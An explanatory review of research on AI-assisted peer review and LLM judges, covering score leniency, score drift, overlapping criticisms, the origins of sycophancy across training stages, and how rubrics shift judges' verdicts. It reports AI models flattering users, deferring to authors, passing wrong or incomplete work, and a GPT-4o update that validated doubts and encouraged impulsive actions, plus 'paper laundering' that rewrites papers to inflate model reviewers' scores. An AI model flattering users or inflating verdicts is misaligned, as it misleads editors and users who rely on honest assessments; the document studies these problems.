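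The researchers also matched papers that had received a model-assisted review with similar papers that had not. Among papers near the acceptance threshold, those with a model-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Authors don't choose whether their reviewer uses a model, so the word "lottery" in the title fits. But matching only accounts for differences the researchers could measure, and comparing reviews of the same paper doesn't control for differences between reviewers. If lenient reviewers were more likely to use models, a gap would appear even if the models had no effect.

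These results are compatible with the ICML trial. The shift from 50% to 53.4% is small, and the trial does not rule out a small effect. The ICLR studies also include reviewers who delegated everything, which both policies in the trial prohibited.

Lenient scores would do less harm if they still separated good papers from bad. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested this on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one human-written and one model-written review, according to Pangram's labels. They used AUC (called AUROC in earlier sections), the chance that an accepted paper scores higher than a rejected one. The AUC was 0.822 for the average score from human-written reviews and 0.710 for the average score from model-written reviews.

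The real difference in judgement is probably smaller than that, because the human scores have the same two advantages as in the comparison by Fichtl and colleagues. The decisions depended partly on the human scores, and those scores average more reviews. With about four reviews per paper and one in five of them model-written, a typical paper in this group would have had one model-written review and two or three human ones. The area chairs also saw the model-written reviews' scores, but ICLR had told them which reviews both of its detectors had flagged, and they may have given these less weight.

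### Rewriting a paper and asking again

Baumann and colleagues also tested how easily an author could raise the score a model gives a paper by having a model rewrite the text, which they call *paper laundering*. They asked GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 to rewrite 60 random ICLR 2026 papers, supplying a model's review of each one. Nobody checked the rewrites or ran new experiments, and each rewrite cost about $0.25. Three model reviewers then scored the new versions. Across four prompts, the average score rose by 0.45 on a ten-point scale.

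Regression to the mean can't explain the increase, because the researchers had not picked the papers for their low scores. Some of the rewritten papers were probably clearer, which could justify a higher score, but most of the edits changed the style, for example by adding hedges ("may", "suggests") and emphasis ("strong", "robust"). The more substantial edits mostly added interpretations that the experiments did not support, which should have lowered the scores. The study would be more convincing if people had scored both versions too. Human reviewers might also have given the new wording higher scores, which would make this a weakness of reviewing in general.

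The gain of 0.45 is larger than the quarter of a point that Li and colleagues obtained by polishing human papers, perhaps because the rewriting model had access to the review and could respond to it. The gain is an average over many papers, so any one paper's score may not rise. The same model can also give an unchanged paper a different score the next time.

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a study of this variation by Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland, published in October 2026. Their models reviewed 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. The steadiest model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. The figure was in the low thirties for two other OpenAI models. The 56.5% in Voss's headline is therefore the share of papers whose score did not change, although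 the headline makes it look like the amount of change.

Giving a paper the same score ten times in a row is a demanding standard. GPT-6-Sol did so for 56.5% of papers. If its chance of giving its usual score were the same on every run, that chance would have to be about 94% to produce this result. For the models with match rates in the low thirties (percent), it would be about 90%. Depending on the model, scores stayed within one point across all ten runs for 91.5% to 100% of papers.

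Voss considers even a one-point change between two readings of the same paper a basic failure in a reviewer. Few human reviewers would pass that test, although nobody can run it properly on people because they remember the paper. Different people certainly disagree by much more than a point. A steady score also isn't necessarily a good one, since a model that gave every paper a 7 would be perfectly repeatable. The variation matters mainly for papers near the pass mark, where a single point can change the outcome and the author can't know that another run would have gone differently.

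### Fewer independent opinions

Conferences ask several people to review each paper because one reviewer may notice what another misses, and because their errors partly cancel out when a committee combines their scores. If two of three reviewers use similar models, the paper gets fewer than three independent reviews.

Gusev measured this by having GPT-6 Luna list the separate criticisms in each review and match those that named the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is

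overlap = number of problems in both reviews ÷ number of problems in the shorter list.

If two reviews of a paper list four and ten problems and share two, their overlap is 50%. The average overlap at ICLR was about 10% before ChatGPT, so human reviewers of the same paper mostly raised different points. The average rose to 12.0% for the 2026 meeting and 21.3% for the 2027 meeting. A third review added an average of 6.12 new problems in 2026 and 5.46 in 2027, although reviews did not list fewer problems.

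Across the two meetings, the criticisms in two reviews that MELD flagged overlapped by 4.5 points more than those in two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar phrasing might make criticisms easier to match, so Gusev had models rewrite pairs of older human reviews without changing their content. This raised the overlap by less than one point, too little to explain the gap.

Overlap also rose between unflagged reviews, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Some of these reviewers may have taken ideas from a model and written them up themselves. But ICLR also changed its form for 2027 to ask for "critical weaknesses" instead of "weaknesses", which may have led both people and models to focus on the same main problems. These figures also call for caution because a language model measured the overlap, nobody checked its matching against human judgement, and two other models wrote all of the study's code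 and text under human supervision. However, three other models gave similar results when they repeated the measurement on a sample.

Baumann and colleagues found the same tendency with a different method. When they had models review 60 papers, the models' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The models also reused stock questions. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" when reviewing 21.7% of its papers, whereas the most common phrases in the actual ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. Ghosh and colleagues, whom Gusev cites, found that model reviewers take more than half of the weaknesses they list from a paper's appendix, which human reviewers often skip. In a sample of ICLR reviews, the share of weaknesses taken from the appendix rose from 11.3% for the 2026 meeting to 27.6% for 2027.

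This makes a model's leniency harder to correct. Two other reviewers can outvote one tired person who is too lenient, but if two of the three reviews come from models that are lenient in the same way, they raise the average score. An author who finds a rewrite that gets a better review from one model can also expect it to work on others, as it did on all three reviewers in the laundering experiment.

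### Whose leniency is it?

When someone submits a model-written review with an inflated score, the model may have suggested the score, but the person chose to use it. If a careful reading would have led to a 4, but the model proposes a 6 and the reviewer enters it without reading the paper, the extra two points come from the model. They reach the committee only because the reviewer didn't check. If the reviewer had already decided on a 6, because a favourable review needs less defending, and asked the model only for supporting text, the leniency is entirely human, though a detector couldn't distinguish this review from the first.

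Workload gives reviewers a motive in either case. ICML received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. The conference required authors to review in return for submitting, so many reviewers had not volunteered, and main-track reviewers wrote about five reviews each. Those who admitted to breaking the rules often blamed the workload or said they were unsure what the rules allowed. Reviewers wrote hurried, superficial reviews long before they had models, but those reviews were usually short and easy for an area chair to spot. With a model, a reviewer can put in just as little effort and still submit a long, confident review.

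The evidence suggests that both contribute. The controlled comparisons showed that many models are more generous than people when they score papers alone. At ICML, where reviewers had a model but were supposed to make the judgement themselves, scores hardly changed. This is consistent with the model's leniency affecting scores mainly when the reviewer lets it decide the verdict, though the trial was not precise enough to prove this. A conference could test the idea more directly by using its existing records to check whether the reviewers who now submit model-written reviews were already lenient in earlier years, and whether their scores follow those that a common model gives to the same papers.

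This kind of leniency benefits whoever happens to draw the reviewer, so it isn't capture in itself. Laundering is closer, since an author deliberately rewrites a paper to please a model and gets a better score. Human reviewers can also be pressured directly. During the ICLR 2026 discussions, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR soon received reports of collusion attempts, threats and harassment that left reviewers feeling pressure to change their scores. It reset all scores to their pre-discussion values and gave every paper a new area chair. Although nobody can threaten a model, the person who submits its review can be frightened into asking for a different one.

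Baumann and colleagues describe an experiment that NeurIPS set up for its 2026 meeting. It randomly assigns volunteers to review without a model, with a model they can use freely, or with one that guides them through set steps. Area chairs then judge the reviews without knowing which method produced them. This should show the effects of assistance more clearly than ICML's comparison of rules, which many people broke. It may still miss the worst cases, because people who volunteer for an experiment on reviewing probably wouldn't paste in a model's verdict unread.

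## Where does the leniency come from, and can it be removed?

A model may review leniently because its training taught it to please people, because the request sets a low bar, or because it cannot tell good work from bad. If it learned to please people, leniency should increase during the part of training that rewards approval, and should appear mainly when the user wrote the work. If the request sets a low bar, leniency should change with the wording of the request. If the model lacks the ability to judge the work, leniency should fade as models improve.

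### Training on approval

Developers usually turn a raw language model into a chatbot in stages:

1. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to requests.
3. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer.
4. A second model, the *preference model*, learns to predict those choices and can then score any answer.
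5. Reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores.

Some developers skip the preference model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices.

Training can turn a slight preference for praise in the data into a strong habit in the chatbot. Suppose an author shows the chatbot a flawed proof, and one answer points out the gap while another praises the proof. If people choose the praise 55 times in 100, the preference model will learn to score it slightly higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to score higher, so unless something limits this, the chatbot may end up praising flawed proofs almost every time.

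In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used 23 features of answers to predict which answer people had chosen in each of 15,000 pairs that Anthropic had collected. Whether an answer matched the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, although people also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. One form of sycophancy, giving kinder feedback on work that the user likes, increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

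On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This fits the approval account well, but the update made several changes at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

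### What the 2026 measurements found

If approval training were the main cause, sycophancy should jump when that training begins. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table shows their results in percent, averaged over the three models.

| Behaviour | After pre-training | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
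|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a right answer when challenged | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the increase in sycophancy came with the example answers. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The raw models were the most sycophantic in the first row, which is the closest to a reviewer facing an author's objection.

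These results point to the developers' choice of example answers, more than people's preferences, as the likely main source of the leniency, but they don't rule out approval training. If some of the example answers came from chatbots that had already learned to please people, the three models could have learned the habit from those answers. The models also learned directly from stored choices, without a preference model, so their behavior may not predict that of a product that learns from live users' ratings. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 17 models, found that alignment tuning increased sycophancy. "Alignment tuning" often covers training on both example answers and preferences, so the two findings may be consistent.

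In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined whether preference data favors agreeable answers. Because agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, they also had a model classify whether each user's claim was valid. In the Anthropic data, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare chatbots, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples people in five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

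There were exceptions. When users of Chatbot Arena made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement, while in Community Alignment it was 2.3 points against it. So how much of a taste for flattery a developer picks up from people depends on whom it asks and what it asks them about.

### When the author is absent

The user of a model reviewer may be an author who wants comments on a draft, but at a conference the user is more often an editor or a fellow scientist, and the author never speaks to the model. Does a habit of pleasing the user help the author in that case?

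Sharma and colleagues' feedback tests suggest that deference to the user makes reviews more lenient only if the user likes the work. They asked five chatbots to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions. The comments were warmer when the user claimed to have written the text or to like it, and colder when the user claimed to dislike it. An editor who expresses doubts about a submission might therefore get a harsher review than the submission deserves.

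Ben Natan and Tsur (2026), in *Not Your Typical Sycophant*, tested whether models favor the user over someone absent. They told four older models that the user and a friend had bet on a factual question, such as which river is the longest, and asked who had won. Each was right half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Mistral Large tended to agree with users when no one else lost as a result, but in the bets they overcompensated and tended to side with the friend.

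The experiment also varied who spoke last, which the studies of objections in conversation had not done. All four models favoured the last answer, and they agreed with users most when the user's answer came last. Models therefore probably defer to authors who reply to a review partly because the reply comes last. The preference for the last answer and the deference to users reinforce each other.

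Other evidence ties the habit to the user. *Ask Don't Tell*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that three models agreed more with claims introduced by "I believe" than by "the user believes". Sycophancy almost disappeared when the input was a question instead of an assertion. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user before the request raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. A conversation with a different person also raised it, so the effect may extend beyond the user's own context.

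Approval training is thus a reasonable explanation for why a model goes easy on its user's draft or gives way to an author's reply. It explains much less well why the judges approved bad comments on student programs, since nobody in those conversations had asked for approval. A general habit of encouragement, learned from the example answers, might still have contributed.

Changing how the exchange is framed may reduce the conversational part of the problem. UK AISI found that having a model rephrase the user's statement as a question reduced sycophancy much more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Hong and colleagues reduced sycophancy in debates by up to 63.8% by having the model take a third-person perspective. A conference could similarly give the model an author's reply as a document to assess, with the claims rewritten as questions.

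### Asking for a stricter review

Changing the rubric can easily change how lenient a judge is. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), four models that label material safe or unsafe were given a more lenient rubric. Between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts changed, depending on the model, almost all from unsafe to safe. A stricter rubric should therefore reduce leniency, but whether it improves the reviews depends on how much sound work the judge then rejects.

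*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) had ten recent models grade 600 answers to very hard exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were wrong answers that they had passed. A long prompt with detailed principles, examples and a step-by-step procedure lowered this to 52.4%, which removed most of the lean towards leniency but hardly changed accuracy. At the study's average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. With the minimal prompt, about 17 of these would be false passes and 4 would be false rejections. With the long prompt, there would be about 11 false passes and 10 false rejections.

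The labels in that study came partly from the judges' own consensus, so an error that nearly all of them shared would count as correct. Code offers a firmer standard of correctness. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, used more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program, and asked five mostly older models whether each program met its requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no. The fullest also asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows the results, in percent, for one of the three sets of tasks.

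| Model | Faulty code caught: verdict only | Faulty code caught: full prompt | Correct code rejected: verdict only | Correct code rejected: full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 100 | 26.2 | 73.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6 | 99.4 | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5 | 94.5 | 25.6 | 34.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3 | 95.1 | 35.9 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 93.9 | 57.3 | 84.1 |

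All five models caught more faults with the full prompt, but they also rejected more correct programs. Gemini's d′, a signal detection measure of how well it tells correct programs from faulty ones, is about 2.0 with either prompt, so the full prompt only made it stricter. On a larger set of tasks, the full prompt made GPT-4o catch nearly all of the 19 faulty programs that it had previously accepted, but its false rejections rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 more correct programs rejected for each extra faulty one caught. A bank might accept this for code that moves money, but programmers who received so many false alarms would probably stop reading the reviews.

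The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation and the correction, so the written analysis can't have informed the verdict. The request to explain and fix faults may have suggested that there were some. Nearly half of the explanations for false rejections claimed a logic error that did not exist, and another 14% cited a requirement that was not in the task.

Asking for analysis before the verdict seems more promising. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) describes a prompt that asks the model to list the task's requirements, check the program against each one, and only then decide, without proposing a correction. With this prompt, the model rejected correct code less often, perhaps because listing the requirements first made it less likely to invent others.

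These models were harsh even with the verdict-only prompt. GPT-4o rejected about a quarter of the correct programs, though it was the most sycophantic of the three models that UK AISI tested. This is hard to explain if learning to please users makes a model lenient towards everyone's work. Since some judges are already too harsh, a developer who tells every judge to be stricter will make those judges worse.

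The same trade-off appears when the developer moves the threshold directly. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), judges reported how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers had to set the threshold at 97% or higher to bring the share of accepted answers down to 35%. The judges had rated most of the rejected answers as probably correct.

A narrower instruction might do better. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has finished a task on a computer. Most were lenient, and two thirds of all errors were incomplete tasks accepted as finished. The study suggests, but did not test, telling the judge to verify completion explicitly. This would target the fault it usually misses instead of making it harsher about everything.

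### Do better judges stop being lenient?

A judge that is unsure about a piece of work may pass it because it can't find a fault. This is a sensible policy if most of the work it sees is good. If uncertainty is the cause of leniency, a more capable judge would be less lenient, because it would be unsure less often.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, July 2026) seems to support this. It audited four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax, another Chinese model family. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult pairs of answers, the more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often when the answers swapped places, with a correlation of −0.957 (the minimum is −1). The smallest Qwen model reversed 32% of its verdicts, and the MiniMax models reversed 12% to 15%.

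But LLMBar does not measure leniency. The judge has to choose one of two answers, so a judge that would approve almost any single answer could still do well. The result concerns position bias, which can be high or low in both harsh and lenient judges.

Accuracy and reversals are also linked by arithmetic. On the pairs where a judge reverses its verdict, its average accuracy over both orders is always 50%. If *f* is the share of pairs on which it reverses its verdict and *a* is its accuracy on the rest, then

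average accuracy = (1 − f) × a + f × 50%.

With *a* at 80%, cutting reversals from 32% to 12% raises accuracy by 6 points even if accuracy on the other pairs doesn't improve. This can't explain the whole correlation, because accuracy rose by more than 20 points between the smallest and largest Qwen models alone. But it means the two measures would tend to move together whatever caused the change.

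The eight judges are not independent cases, because the MiniMax releases performed much alike. The correlation may be due in large part to the difference between the two families. On two of the other three datasets, the largest Qwen model scored slightly below the smallest, so larger size did not always help. The audit reports the result as an association and makes no claim about the mechanism.

Direct evidence on leniency is mixed. The best judges in *OSReward* were about equally good at recognising success and failure, as the ability account predicts. But in *SLMJury* (2026), 60–65% of the three best small judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges had the correct answers to compare against, which removes most of the difficulty, but their errors with the minimal prompt were still mostly false passes. On the items where nearly all the judges agreed,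 every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass, while every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection. Both are capable models, so ability can't account for that difference. Gemini may have favoured the answers because another Gemini model had written them.

Good judgement requires ability, because changing the pass mark does not help a judge recognise more faults. But ability does not determine where a judge sets its pass mark.

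### Training a model to judge

Developers can also train a model specifically to judge, and preference models are the most common example. Sharma and colleagues tested the one behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. For each, they compared a sycophantic answer, which persuasively agreed with the user's mistake, to an answer that corrected it. The preference model scored the sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the correction usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer won 45% of the time.

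The test was severe because the researchers picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts for its high score with a similar preference model. Such answers are probably more persuasive than most of those the Claude 2 model was trained on. Much the same problem arises when authors rewrite their papers to score well with a model reviewer. People were also less reliable on the harder misconceptions, so collecting more choices from people without expert knowledge would not necessarily fix the judge.

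The decision models that were sensitive to the order of the answers show that specialised training doesn't remove other biases either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* argues that a model trained on a judge's verdicts inherits the judge's blind spots, meaning the particular right answers that the judge rejects, but not its knowledge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that the judge's instructions can have a similar effect. They trained a small Llama model with a judge that rewarded harmless-sounding values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with a rubric that played those values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to cause this, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

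### Can a model without interests be captured?

One objection to the comparison with regulators is that a model has nothing to gain from being lenient, so its leniency would be just an error.

However, a reviewer can serve others' interests without having a stake of its own, as Kwak's account of bank regulators suggests. The people who train a model and those who deploy it can both introduce such interests.

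The incentive to train agreeable models is commercial. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that people trusted a sycophantic model more than one that wasn't. A company that sells reviews to authors therefore has a reason to keep its product agreeable, even if the journal that later receives the paper would prefer a stricter one. Yang, Zehr and colleagues make a similar point about chatbots, whose developers tend to gain from the extra use while users bear most of the risk. But this incentive doesn't prove that companies make their models sycophantic on purpose. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal rewarded what users liked in the moment, but the company called the result a mistake and withdrew the update.

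Deployment gives an interested party more direct control. Whoever runs the reviewer chooses the model and writes the rubric, and looser wording alone changed a third or more of the safety verdicts. A software company in a hurry to release a product could tell its review agent to block only severe faults. That might be a sensible way to avoid false alarms or a way to get bad code approved, and the verdicts would look the same in either case. To tell which it was, an investigator would need to know who changed the rubric, why, and what they knew about the faults it would let through.
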